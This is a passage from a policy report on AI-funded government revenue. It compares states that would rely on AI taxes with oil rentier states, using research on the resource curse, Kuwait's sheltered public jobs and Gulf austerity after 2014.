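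These percentages are not comparable with an ordinary corporate tax rate, because the tax applies to the whole 120, including the starting capital, and not just to the gain of 20. A tax on the gain alone would need a rate of 24% to raise the same 4.8.

In this case, the government would depend entirely on AI for its revenue. It would receive its 4.8 whether or not people worked or shopped. The model assumes that the government would give all of it to them, because its goal is to maximise their welfare. The model therefore shows how much a benevolent government should take from AI, but not why a real government would stay benevolent when its people contributed nothing to its budget.

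Even the benevolent government would have a reason to favour AI, because everyone's future income would depend on how fast AI capital grew. If human-run farms or hospitals used land and electricity that AI could have used more productively, they would slow that growth. Officials could then argue that shrinking the protected sector would benefit the people it was meant to serve. Taxes on AI hardware would create the same incentive, while a token tax that only final consumers paid would work more like a consumption tax.

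### Which governments would have AI revenue to depend on?

Governments may never reach this position, because they are not very good at taxing capital. US federal rates are up to 37% on income from work, 21% on corporate profits and up to 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The last two can apply to the same money, so the gap between taxes on work and capital can be smaller than these rates suggest. If a company earns $100, pays $21 in tax and distributes the rest to a shareholder who pays 23.8%, the government collects almost $40.

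Capital is taxed lightly in practice mainly because much of its income escapes shareholder taxes, and some escapes corporate tax. Axios notes that investors hold a lot of capital in tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments. Shareholders can also defer capital gains tax by not selling. Korinek and Lockwood add that companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts roughly the ordinary return on their investments. The effective tax rate can even be negative on debt-financed investments. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* likewise notes that companies in the current boom may reduce their taxable income in the short term by deducting what they spend on AI.

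A legislature could change these rules, but Rogoff (2025), a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gives reasons why this would probably be difficult. Capital tends to be more concentrated and politically powerful than labour, and it can move freely across borders. For the same reasons, a government that came to rely on AI firms would find it hard to refuse their demands.

The United States is better placed than most countries to collect AI revenue. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, above the Congressional Budget Office's projection. The gain could be smaller if more of the new income went to lightly taxed capital. American companies' pre-tax earnings had already grown by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according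 to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). Even with 3.3% more revenue, the government would still depend overwhelmingly on its people.

AI could also ease pressure on the budget without supplying much of the revenue. An interview published by Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences discusses four scenarios for AI's effect on the US economy, all of which reduce the national debt by 39 to 49% of GDP over 30 years. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a summary of the same research in World Commerce Review, attributes most of the improvement to public spending falling relative to GDP. In an article in The News, however, Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects only a tiny effect on the debt over a decade, partly because Social Security claims rise with average wages. The human-run sector has a similar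 problem because its workers' pay would have to keep up with pay elsewhere.

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate six scenarios for an average OECD country. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat under their most favourable assumptions and falls by up to 15% under the least favourable. Once the government has paid to support displaced workers, the loss reaches 28%.

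Governments lose revenue in several ways. Some income moves from wages to profits, which the average OECD country taxes less. Some goes to AI companies based abroad, whose profits the government may have no right to tax. And some reaches consumers as lower prices or free services, which benefit them but are not taxable income. The paper presents these results as illustrations of the risk, not predictions, and says countries are likely to differ widely.

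Growth may not make up for lost tax revenue in every country either. OECD research reported by The Financial Express finds that AI could raise productivity in Italy and Japan by only half as much as in the United States, because firms there adopt it more slowly and the industries that could benefit are smaller. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues that the vast majority of countries should worry about losing their tax bases, because governments coordinate weakly on tax. It proposes a global tax on corporate profits with higher rates for the most profitable firms. Without such a tax or something similar, AI revenue could be concentrated in a few countries, while the rest lose tax revenue from wages and gain little in return.

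A shift in revenue to the AI-run economy is therefore most plausible in countries that host large AI firms and manage to tax them. A country that imported its AI would still rely on taxing its own people's earnings and spending, so it would have good reason to keep them in work but might struggle to pay for a subsidy.

For an importing country, keeping AI out of a sector could be good for the budget, as it was in the tutoring example when the AI firms booked their profits abroad. A VAT on the foreign firms' fees might recover only a little of the tax that local workers used to pay. A ban on AI accountants, say, would still make accounting more expensive for local businesses. They could lose customers to foreign rivals that used AI, which would eventually reduce tax revenue. But a finance minister there would have much less to gain from lifting the ban than one in a country where the AI firm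 paid its taxes.

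## Do governments that need less tax from citizens answer to them less?

A country that hosts large AI firms and manages to tax them could one day raise most of its public money from a few companies. The argument rests on the assumption that its government would then favour those companies over its citizens. No government has been in this position yet, but many have relied on oil revenue, and researchers have studied for more than fifty years whether such governments answer less to their people. Most published studies conclude that they do.

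This finding, called the political resource curse, is the best evidence for comparing AI-funded governments to rentier states, a comparison made by both Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine. But other researchers dispute the finding, and much of the evidence for it concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, whereas protected human sectors would probably exist mainly in democracies.

### Where the theory came from

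Hossein Mahdavy introduced the concept of the rentier state in a 1970 essay on Iran. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), he defined such states by how much rent they received directly from foreign companies, governments and individuals. Oil rents were especially important because oil production had so little connection to the rest of the economy. Mahdavy wrote mostly about Iran's industrial development, but he ended by remarking that a government that could grow without taxing its people was independent of them and had more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

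In the 1980s several scholars, including Beblawi and Luciani in their 1987 volume, turned this remark into a theory. They reversed the old slogan about taxation and representation, arguing that a government that did not tax its people would not have to represent them. The main job of such a state was to hand out money, whereas an ordinary state had to collect it first.

The early evidence came from case studies of Middle Eastern countries with long histories of autocracy, so these scholars claimed that oil kept existing rulers secure, not that it had caused the autocracy. Even this claim had a large exception in Iran, where a revolution overthrew the Shah nine years after Mahdavy's essay. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that oil money had let the Shah rule without an alliance with any independent social class, which also left his regime with few allies in Iranian society.

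In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross examined the theory statistically, using yearly data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. The study measured oil exports as a share of the economy, not oil money as a share of government revenue, so it did not directly test whether the source of a government's revenue matters. Smith and Waldner note that Ross also relied on a different explanation. Countries tend to become more democratic as they grow richer, and Ross argued that wealth from oil has little or none of this effect.

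### Missing taxes or extra money?

Oil revenue could weaken accountability because the government no longer has to bargain with citizens for taxes. If people can move away or refuse to pay, a ruler may have to offer them a say in how the money is spent. Oil revenue also gives the government more to spend on patronage (jobs and favours for its supporters) and on repressing its opponents. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, treat these as separate processes, which can operate together.

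If the harm comes from collecting less tax from citizens, a government could avoid it by continuing to tax them, however much AI firms also paid. But this would do little good if the harm comes from the extra money itself.

Ross tested the missing-taxes explanation in a 2004 article, again with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Under this explanation, people might demand representation whenever their taxes rise, or only when taxes rise by more than the services they get in return. If a government takes another $1,000 from every household and spends it all on better schools, the tax burden rises, but people get what they paid for. Ross found no evidence that a heavier tax burden leads to democracy by itself, but countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to services.

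People who had lost their wages and lived on payments from an AI-funded state would pay very little tax for what they received. Ross's result suggests that they would put little pressure on the government, and worse services might not change this much. Halving services would double the tax they paid for each unit of service, but that would still be very little. This stretches the result a long way, though. Parents who lose a good school have reasons to be angry besides the tax they paid for it, and in a democracy they can vote.

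### Did oil only start to matter in the 1970s?

The best-known challenge to the resource curse came from Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo in 2011. Their main analysis used data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 to test whether countries became less democratic as their income from natural resources rose. This avoids a serious weakness of earlier studies, which compared countries with one another. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, but comparing Saudi Arabia with its own past removes any difference that stays constant over time.

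Haber and Menaldo did not find that income from natural resources generally weakens democracy. They examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 it seemed to increase, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. A country can become more democratic after finding oil, but less so than it would have without the oil. To detect this, researchers have to compare oil producers with other countries. Andersen and Ross made this comparison separately for the years before and after 1980, counting a country as an oil producer if its oil income was above $100 a head.

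| Chance of a transition to democracy in a given year | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

After 1980, the yearly rate of democratic transitions more than doubled in countries without much oil but hardly changed in oil producers. If the later rates held for 20 years, a country without much oil would have a 53% chance of a democratic transition in that time, compared with 27% for an oil producer. Among countries with oil income above $500 a head, the yearly rate after 1980 was only 0.74%.

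Andersen and Ross think the change came about because governments began keeping more of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies took most of the rent from oil outside the West. Governments then renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies' assets. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross suggest that this money let autocrats withstand the pressure for democracy that spread through much of the world in the 1980s and 1990s. They acknowledge they cannot prove this without better data on when each country nationalised its oil.

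It's also possible that oil had little to block until that pressure arrived. Smith and Waldner describe a study of 46 African countries in which reliance on natural resources made no appreciable difference until 1990, when the end of the Cold War set off democratic reforms across the continent. That was more than a decade after the main wave of nationalisations.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the parallel with AI is close. A country could host an enormous AI industry without any change in its politics, as long as the firms kept most of their profits. The danger would begin once the government managed to tax those profits, which many economists want governments to do as wages shrink.

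Even so, Andersen and Ross calculate that oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, or about 4.5% if oil affects only the authoritarian ones.

### Measuring where the money comes from

Rentier-state theory concerns government revenue, but most researchers had measured oil production or exports because the revenue data were poor. Prichard and colleagues used a new dataset covering 188 countries from 1990 to 2010. They distinguished between revenue that a government collects from its citizens and revenue from narrow, relatively captive sources such as oil companies.

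They put taxes on oil and mining companies in the second group along with royalties, because they see no political difference between the two. Their measure of tax reliance is:

tax reliance = taxes not derived from natural resources / total government revenue

Suppose a government raises 60 from income and sales taxes, 25 from corporate tax on oil companies, and 15 from oil royalties. A conventional database might report that 85% of its revenue comes from taxes. Prichard and colleagues' measure of tax reliance would be 60%, because it excludes the tax on oil companies.

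Average tax reliance was below 60% in 29 countries. Only three of them, Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela, were democracies on average over the period, even by a very loose definition. This does not show that low tax reliance kept the others from becoming democratic, because many were autocracies before they had much oil.

Prichard and colleagues therefore also estimated how tax reliance affects the chance that a country changes its form of government in a given year. The figures below are for a country at peace, with the average income and growth of a developing country.

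| Tax reliance | Autocracy becomes a democracy | Democracy becomes an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 7.4% |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to protected sectors. At a risk of 7.4% a year, a democracy would have less than an even chance of lasting a decade. But the estimate is very uncertain. The data contain only 16 transitions from democracy to autocracy, and at 20% tax reliance the margin of error runs from no risk to about 19% a year.

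The figures are also for a country with an income of about $2,700 per person. Richer democracies are more stable, and raising income to $40,000 in the same equation reduces the risk at 20% tax reliance to about 0.25% a year. This is an extrapolation, since very few countries have been rich and democratic while relying so little on ordinary taxes. Still, applying the 7.4% to a country like Britain or the United States would be a mistake.

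Low tax reliance may also be a sign of a weak state. In the main estimates for democracies, non-tax revenue had no clear effect by itself, and the risk of collapse was highest where high non-tax revenue was combined with very poor tax collection. Prichard and colleagues warn that tax collection may partly reflect a state's general capability. A government that cannot collect income tax may also struggle to control its army or run an election. A government that relied on AI taxes would be different, because it would need a very capable tax office to tax highly mobile and profitable companies.

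In autocracies, the evidence points more to extra non-tax revenue than to a lack of taxation as the obstacle to democracy. An autocracy with non-tax revenue worth 2% of GDP had a 4.2% chance of becoming democratic in a given year, compared with 1.6% at 10% of GDP and 0.4% at 20%. The effect of tax collection varied from one method to another and was usually too small to distinguish from zero. If AI revenue worked the same way, keeping an income tax would not be enough to make the government answer to its citizens, because it would still have the AI money to spend.

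Estimates of the effect's size vary widely by method. Tax reliance averaged 91% in Senegal and 22% in Nigeria. A country that moved from Senegal's level to Nigeria's would eventually lose about 80 points on a 100-point scale of democracy by one method, and about 14 by another. A loss of 80 points would turn most democracies into dictatorships, whereas many could lose 14 and still hold competitive elections.

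Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in the published version of *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, conclude that the resource curse is real and comes mainly from changes in the make-up of government revenue. They find that it works over the long term, and that changes in resource wealth do not quickly produce major political changes. They also find that oil matters more than minerals, because governments are better at turning oil wealth into revenue. If AI revenue had a similar effect, a government could depend on it for years before anything seemed wrong, so an early period in which the shield held up well would not be much reassurance.

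### How general is the curse?

Smith and Waldner accept that most published research supports the resource curse, but they doubt that it is a general law. Some researchers use the term to mean that oil makes countries less democratic, some that it helps existing dictatorships survive, and others that it stabilises any kind of government. Smith and Waldner also think very few studies can rule out that something else explains both a country's reliance on oil and its politics.

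Smith and Waldner find that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that even this evidence is misleading, because small Gulf states such as Qatar might not exist as separate countries without oil. If oil helped several tiny monarchies stay independent, counting each as another oil-rich autocracy exaggerates oil's effect on how countries are governed. Once Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse. They also suggest that oil has helped new democracies survive in some parts of the world.

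This is hard to reconcile with Prichard and colleagues' results, which became only slightly weaker when they left out the Middle East and North Africa. The two teams use different data and methods, and neither result settles the matter. But oil producers have followed very different paths since the early 1980s. Those in Latin America became democratic, those in the Middle East mostly did not, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia varied. Smith and Waldner attribute these differences partly to each country's political institutions and alliances. Oil money probably helped some dictatorships survive, but it is much less likely that it has the same effect everywhere.

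Prichard and colleagues describe the political scientist Thad Dunning's argument that oil can even make democracy easier to accept in very unequal countries. The rich there may resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them heavily. If the government can pay for schools and hospitals with oil money, the rich have less to fear from elections.

AI revenue would probably not have this benefit. A government can collect oil money without taxing its rich citizens, but a tax on AI profits would take money from the companies' owners, who might be among the richest people in the country. Those owners would have strong reason to fear what voters might do. Dunning's argument could apply only where the state owned a large share of the AI-run economy, or where the taxed profits belonged to foreigners.

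### What happens when a state starts to tax people

Comparisons between countries cannot show how taxes affect the people who pay them, but an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, gives better evidence. In 2016 the provincial government began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit first. In those neighbourhoods, they went door to door, registered owners and asked them to pay. In the others, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and almost nobody did.

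Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* reports that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. The campaign also made residents more likely to attend town hall meetings with officials or submit an evaluation of the provincial government. Participation rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in travel costs and time to take part. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

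People whom the collectors had registered as taxpayers participated more, but those who paid participated no more than those who didn't, so the act of paying was not what made people participate. Weigel thinks residents were most likely bargaining. Most of their comments at the meetings asked for better public services or a more inclusive government in return for future taxes. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion, and asked, "so why should we pay?" Another possible reason is that the campaign convinced people the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth petitioning.

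This is good evidence that taxation can make people demand more from their government. It does not show that the government met those demands, or that lifelong taxpayers would become passive if they stopped paying. They would already know how to complain, and they would have schools, pensions and hospitals to defend.

Most people in rich countries also cannot bargain the way residents of Kananga did. A homeowner there could refuse to pay and would probably get away with it, but an office worker in Germany cannot refuse, because the employer deducts income tax before paying wages. Such workers have already lost most of their power to withhold tax, yet their governments still answer to them, presumably because they can vote, strike and sue. If so, the loss of income tax would matter less than the argument implies, though the loss of jobs could still matter a great deal, because people without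 jobs cannot strike.

### Do people guard tax money more closely?

A government might also escape scrutiny if people care less about money that did not come from them. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) tested this idea with 1,863 people in Blora, a resource-rich district in Central Java, Indonesia, shortly before an election for district head. One group paid a simulated tax to the district government and learned what share of its budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and learned what share came from windfalls, such as transfers from the central government.

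People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and more likely to stop supporting the incumbent. They showed little sign of being more willing to take part in politics in general. The exercise seems to have worked by making people feel the budget belonged to them. People in the windfall group were less interested in finding out what the government was doing, but no more tolerant of waste when they learned about it.

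This result would be worrying for a protected sector, because voters who did not feel that the budget was theirs might never notice unfilled posts or a shrinking subsidy. But Paler's work also suggests that they would object if told. In an overlapping experiment, Paler told some participants how the district had spent its money. Those who received bad news became more active and less supportive of the incumbent.

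According to FORRT's entry on *Keeping the Public Purse* in its atlas of replications, another team reran Paler's analysis using the original data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked. That makes a simple calculation error less likely but does not show that the experiment would have the same result elsewhere.

Other evidence suggests that governments might not become less accountable when they need less tax from citizens. In survey experiments in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people were about as willing to hold leaders to account for oil and aid money as for taxes. Both countries are much poorer than those likely to host large AI firms, but the result counts against any theory that people naturally lose interest in money they did not pay.

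Alvarado (2024) studied the question in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. The survey experiment kept the size of the budget the same but varied whether the money came from local taxes or mining fees, and how strongly people felt that it was theirs. People's sense of ownership was easier to change for taxes than for mining fees. But people who knew little about the taxes they paid felt less ownership of that revenue.

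This last finding is relevant to the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend when AI has taken over most work. In countries where shops include VAT in the price, people may pay tax every day without thinking of themselves as taxpayers. A government could then depend on their spending while they had little sense that the budget was their money. But people might feel that AI revenue was theirs if they believed AI companies had built their systems from everyone's writing and pictures. No experiment mentioned here tests either possibility.

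### Do governments spend tax money better?

Governments can ignore what citizens demand, so how they spend different kinds of revenue also matters. In a 2017 study, the economist Lucie Gadenne examined a programme that helped Brazilian municipalities collect more of their own taxes. The municipalities used the extra tax revenue to increase the quantity and quality of their school facilities. When they received more grant money, which they were equally free to spend, their public facilities did not measurably improve.

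Luis Martínez made a similar comparison in Colombia between property taxes and oil royalties. Extra tax revenue improved local public services more than extra royalties did. Each study compares local governments within a single country, which share a constitution and national laws, so this evidence is more persuasive than comparisons between countries such as Norway and Nigeria.

One explanation is that voters watch tax money more closely. Another, unrelated to accountability, is that tax revenue is steadier than oil royalties, which rise and fall with the price of oil. A sensible mayor would hesitate to hire teachers with money that might disappear next year, whereas an improved tax office keeps bringing in revenue. If this explains the difference, the stability of AI revenue would matter more than who paid it. A steady tax on AI firms might support teachers' salaries as well as an income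 tax does, unlike a tax that depended on a few companies' profits in a volatile market.

The reason matters less to the teachers, because a government that avoided long-term commitments due to volatile revenue could still leave a protected school with too few staff. But that shortage would be easier to fix than one caused by indifference, since the government could save money in good years to spend in bad ones.

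### Would taxes on AI firms count as taxes?

A levy on AI profits is legally a tax. If a government raised half its revenue from AI firms and half from its people's wages and spending, official statistics could report that all of it came from taxes. But if Prichard and colleagues' reasoning about oil companies also applies to AI firms, the government's tax reliance would be 50%, lower than in all but a small minority of countries in their data.

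AI firms fit that group only partly. They would be a narrow source of revenue, because a few companies might pay most of the tax, but not a captive one, because they could move abroad. A dictator with an oilfield can ignore almost everyone. A government that depended on AI firms could ignore people who paid no tax, but it would still have to bargain with the firms.

A democracy that came to rely on AI revenue would also start with courts, opposition parties and voters who expect the government to respond to them. Most of the countries in these studies that relied heavily on oil were already autocratic when the money arrived, and the oil helped them stay that way. The research gives some reason to worry about a democracy reliant on AI, mainly because of Prichard and colleagues' estimates for democracies with low tax reliance. But it is much stronger evidence that revenue from sources other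 than citizens' taxes helps dictators resist democracy than that such revenue would cause an established democracy to decay.

Another gap between this research and the argument is that the cross-country studies measure how democratic a government is, while the argument is about whether it would keep a promise to one group of workers. A fully democratic government might break the promise because most voters wanted it to. An autocrat who answered to nobody might still keep thousands of people in sheltered jobs, because handing out jobs is a long-standing way to buy loyalty.

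## Do states funded by oil protect sheltered jobs or neglect them?

The oil monarchies of the Gulf have given their citizens sheltered jobs for decades. About four in five working Kuwaitis work for the state, while foreigners fill the vast majority of jobs in private firms. These governments need very little of their citizens' output, because oil pays for almost everything. Foreign workers are in roughly the position AI would be in if a country protected a human sector. They could probably do much of the citizens' work for less, and governments increasingly keep them out of it.

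*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) points out that researchers have made two opposite predictions about what a government will do with oil money, and that there are examples to support each. Some oil states, for instance, do almost nothing for their people.

### Generosity or neglect?

*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) describes states that were generous with their oil money. Oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue in the Arab oil states at the time, but producing and distributing it took no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force. Most other people lived by distributing or spending the money it brought in. Rulers used that money to buy loyalty, and most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. In Beblawi's account, civil servants were not very productive and usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. The political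 scientist Terry Lynn Karl expected similar generosity in democratic Venezuela before Hugo Chávez.

Beblawi applied the term "rentier" only to economies that depend on rent from abroad. Rent from inside a country has to come from somebody's production, so a state that depends on it still needs a productive class at home. An AI-run economy could remove that need, because it could produce a great deal at home with hardly any people.

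The prediction of neglect comes mostly from formal models. In work by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, a small elite keeps the rents for itself and does not need a healthy domestic economy to get rich. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, set out the ruler's budget like this:

R + N × r × φ(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

The left side is revenue. R is "free resources", such as oil money and foreign aid, which arrive whether or not citizens work. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and φ(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the amount of public goods, g. The right side is spending. Public goods cost p each, and the ruler also pays a private reward, z, to each of the W supporters needed to stay in power. The ruler can spend whatever is left over.

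A ruler funded by oil has little financial reason to provide public goods, as Drago and Laine argue about schools. Some public goods, such as a free press and the right to assemble, also make it easier for people to organise a revolt. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, rulers with plenty of free resources, such as oil revenue, therefore cut public goods when a revolt threatens, while rulers who depend on taxes provide more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report the same pattern in real governments.

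This is the selectorate theory that Goldstein and Salib rely on, but its result is much bleaker for a dictatorship, where the leader needs few supporters to stay in power. Taxes on AI firms would probably resemble oil revenue more than ordinary taxes, since the firms would need courts and electricity but few educated workers.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog compare child mortality in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when each came under a ruler who would stay for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both had natural resource rents of slightly above $8,000 per person.

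| Deaths per 1,000 live births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, for comparison | 32 | 89 |

The figures are for child mortality in Oman but infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea. Child mortality includes infant deaths, so if those labels are right, the true gap is even wider. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small entourage kept the oil wealth, and the state hardly existed outside the security services. Yet Obiang stayed in power as long as Oman's sultan did, so neglect doesn't necessarily bring a ruler down.

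Oman started out the same way. Oil revenue began in the 1960s under Sultan Said, who refused to share it. In 1968 the government allocated 75% of its budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Said thought schools would breed rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

An insurgency nevertheless began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country. Their main grievance was that Oman remained poor while its oil income grew and its neighbours prospered. Another group began organising young people across the rest of Oman in 1969. In July 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing.

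Qaboos had the same oil but spent the income differently. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Total government spending more than doubled in 1971, but oil income was growing so fast that spending was still only 92% of revenue. Defence and security still received 45% of a much larger budget in 1975, and by 1976 the government had defeated the rebellion.

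Eibl and Hertog reconstruct these decisions from confidential British diplomatic papers, which show that both Qaboos and the British thought development was necessary to prevent a revolution. The papers are good evidence about motives, and the case is more useful because the oil was there before the policy changed. But British advisers had unusual influence in Oman, and the coup was also a family quarrel.

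### Which threats buy welfare?

Eibl and Hertog argue that an oil-rich elite would rather keep the money, and shares it widely only when an organised mass movement threatens to overthrow the regime. A brief riot is not enough, and a ruler can settle a quarrel within the elite by paying off a few people. Oil revenue lets the government pay for both soldiers and schools, whereas a poor government facing the same movement may have to choose between them.

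Separatist movements should not have the same effect. People who want their own state usually care about who governs them, which better clinics across the country do not change. Governments tend to treat separatism as a military problem, and some punish the rebellious region by withdrawing public services.

To test this theory, Eibl and Hertog used expert ratings of how serious a threat such movements posed in each country and year. They counted a country as oil-rich if its oil rents were consistently at least $500 per person. Their main method, generalised synthetic control, combines data from unthreatened countries to estimate what would have happened in a threatened country without the threat. The combined data closely match the threatened country's record before the threat began, and any later difference is the estimated effect. The table shows the average effect on secondary school enrolment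 over the 15 years after the threat began, in percentage points.

| Type of movement | Oil-rich countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks to take over the central government | +15.0 (9 countries) | −0.5 (13 countries) |
| Separatist | +0.4 (4 countries) | −5.5 (6 countries) |

Access to health care and basic education also became more equal in oil-rich countries whose central government was under threat. In oil-rich countries facing separatist threats, access to education became more equal, but primary enrolment fell by about 9 points.

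They checked these results with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed in threatened and unthreatened countries. In this analysis, the effect grows with oil income for secondary enrolment and for equal access to health care and education, but the pattern for primary enrolment is unclear.

The 15-point rise is large, but it comes from nine countries, and movements do not arise at random. Eibl and Hertog find the effect only for left-wing movements, which are the most likely to demand redistribution. They could not test whether unthreatened oil states do less for their people than states without oil. They measured schooling and health rather than jobs because historical data on public employment are very patchy.

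Eibl and Hertog's finding seems to contradict Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who conclude that rulers with free resources respond to a threat by cutting public goods. Part of the explanation may be that the two teams have different public goods in mind, since a threatened ruler can open schools while closing newspapers. Eibl and Hertog also find that repression increased, so oil-rich rulers seem to use both repression and public services.

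Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that sharing a large portion of oil wealth with citizens can prevent conflict, but sharing a small portion can trigger it. If the same held for AI revenue, a government that feared its citizens would have reason to fund either a large protected sector or none.

### Kuwait's sheltered jobs

Kuwait has gone furthest in turning oil money into jobs. Its policy combines what this report calls subsidy and exclusion. In June 2026, the state employed 397,165 Kuwaitis, or 80.1% of employed Kuwaitis, according to official figures in the Global Payroll Association's *Public-private employment divide persists*. The government has also replaced foreign staff with citizens, raising the Kuwaiti share of state employees from 74% in 2010 to 80% in 2024, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait continues to face an imbalance in population*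 (2024).

The International Monetary Fund's review of Kuwait's economy, *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), finds that public jobs there pay 40 to 60% more than comparable private jobs, with shorter hours and better job security. The public wage bill came to more than 31% of GDP in the 2024/25 financial year. Oil and the country's investment fund pay for most of it, since revenue from all other sources is only about 6% of GDP.

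Kuwait's wage bill has also held up against inflation, which can gradually reduce the value of a subsidy. Basic pay does not rise with prices, and the government has not revised it for decades. But ministries have added allowances, now of about 60 types, which make up as much as 70% of some salaries.

The number of claimants is a bigger problem. Kuwait has a young and fast-growing population, and the IMF projects that the wage bill could reach 45% of GDP by 2050 if hiring continues at the current pace. In the earlier worked example, the subsidy became easier to afford because the AI-run economy grew much faster than the sector it supported. Kuwait's oil sector, by contrast, shrank by 4.2% in 2023 and 6.9% in 2024.

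The Kuwaiti system protects workers' incomes better than the quality of their work. Pay and promotion depend more on years of service than on performance, and the IMF finds that Kuwait lags behind its neighbours and countries of similar income in education and government effectiveness. Poor performance may matter little if jobs exist to share out oil money, but it would matter a great deal in a protected human sector, whose supporters want children to have human teachers who actually teach.

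Private business in the Gulf shows how a rule that excludes outsiders from work can fail in a similar way. Oil states reserved most trades and professions for nationals but did not have enough skilled nationals to fill them. According to Beblawi, this created the *kafil*, or sponsor, a citizen who lets a foreigner trade under the citizen's name in return for a share of the proceeds. A law that reserved accountancy for people could have the same result, with human accountants charging a fee to sign whatever an AI system had prepared.

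### What happened when oil prices fell?

Oil prices crashed in 2014, and by early 2016 a barrel cost about $27. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers report in *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2019) that most Gulf governments cut energy subsidies, which made electricity, fuel and water more expensive. Governments also charged new fees for public services, taxed cigarettes and junk food, and agreed to introduce a value-added tax. Leaders across the region presented these changes as permanent, unlike the temporary savings of earlier slumps.

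Governments made some effort to protect poorer citizens. Saudi Arabia redirected cash payments towards people on low incomes, and Bahrain delayed cuts to food subsidies. Oman responded partly by strengthening its job protections, with new limits on foreign labour that were meant to leave more jobs for Omanis. Such limits are tempting when money is short because they add nothing to the government's wage bill.

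Young people lost some of the protection their parents had. Gengler and colleagues quote a 20-year-old Saudi who worked at McDonald's and said the older generation would "get out of university and get a government job". A government can shrink a sheltered sector without dismissing anybody if it stops hiring, and the people who lose out may never have had a job in that sector to defend.

Kuwait resisted change longer than most oil states. By early 2026 it still had no value-added tax, and the share of state jobs held by citizens had kept rising after the crash. It could afford this partly because of its investment fund, which the IMF estimates is worth more than six times annual GDP. But in 2024, for the first time in a decade, Kuwaitis filled more new jobs in private firms than in the public sector, as government hiring slowed and many employees retired. In January 2026, Kuwait's Civil Service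 Council approved changes that tie allowances to performance.

The IMF wants Kuwait to go further, by raising public pay more slowly than prices and hiring no more people than retire. A government could use the same methods to let a protected human sector decline quietly. The IMF recommends them for ordinary budgetary reasons, and a government could follow its advice without any hostility towards public employees.

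### What would Qataris give up?

Gengler and colleagues tested which benefits citizens value most in Qatar, which has about 350,000 citizens and earned more than $175,000 per citizen from oil and gas in 2018. When they asked people to rate eight benefits, respondents rated nearly all of them essential. So in a 2016 survey of 812 Qataris, they asked people to imagine that the state had to cut spending and to choose between two baskets of two benefits each. A computer picked the benefits at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one raised or lowered a basket's chance of being chosen.

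| Benefit in the basket | Change in the chance of choosing it, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Free education | +13 |
| Free health care | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government job opportunities | +4 |
| Land allotment | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

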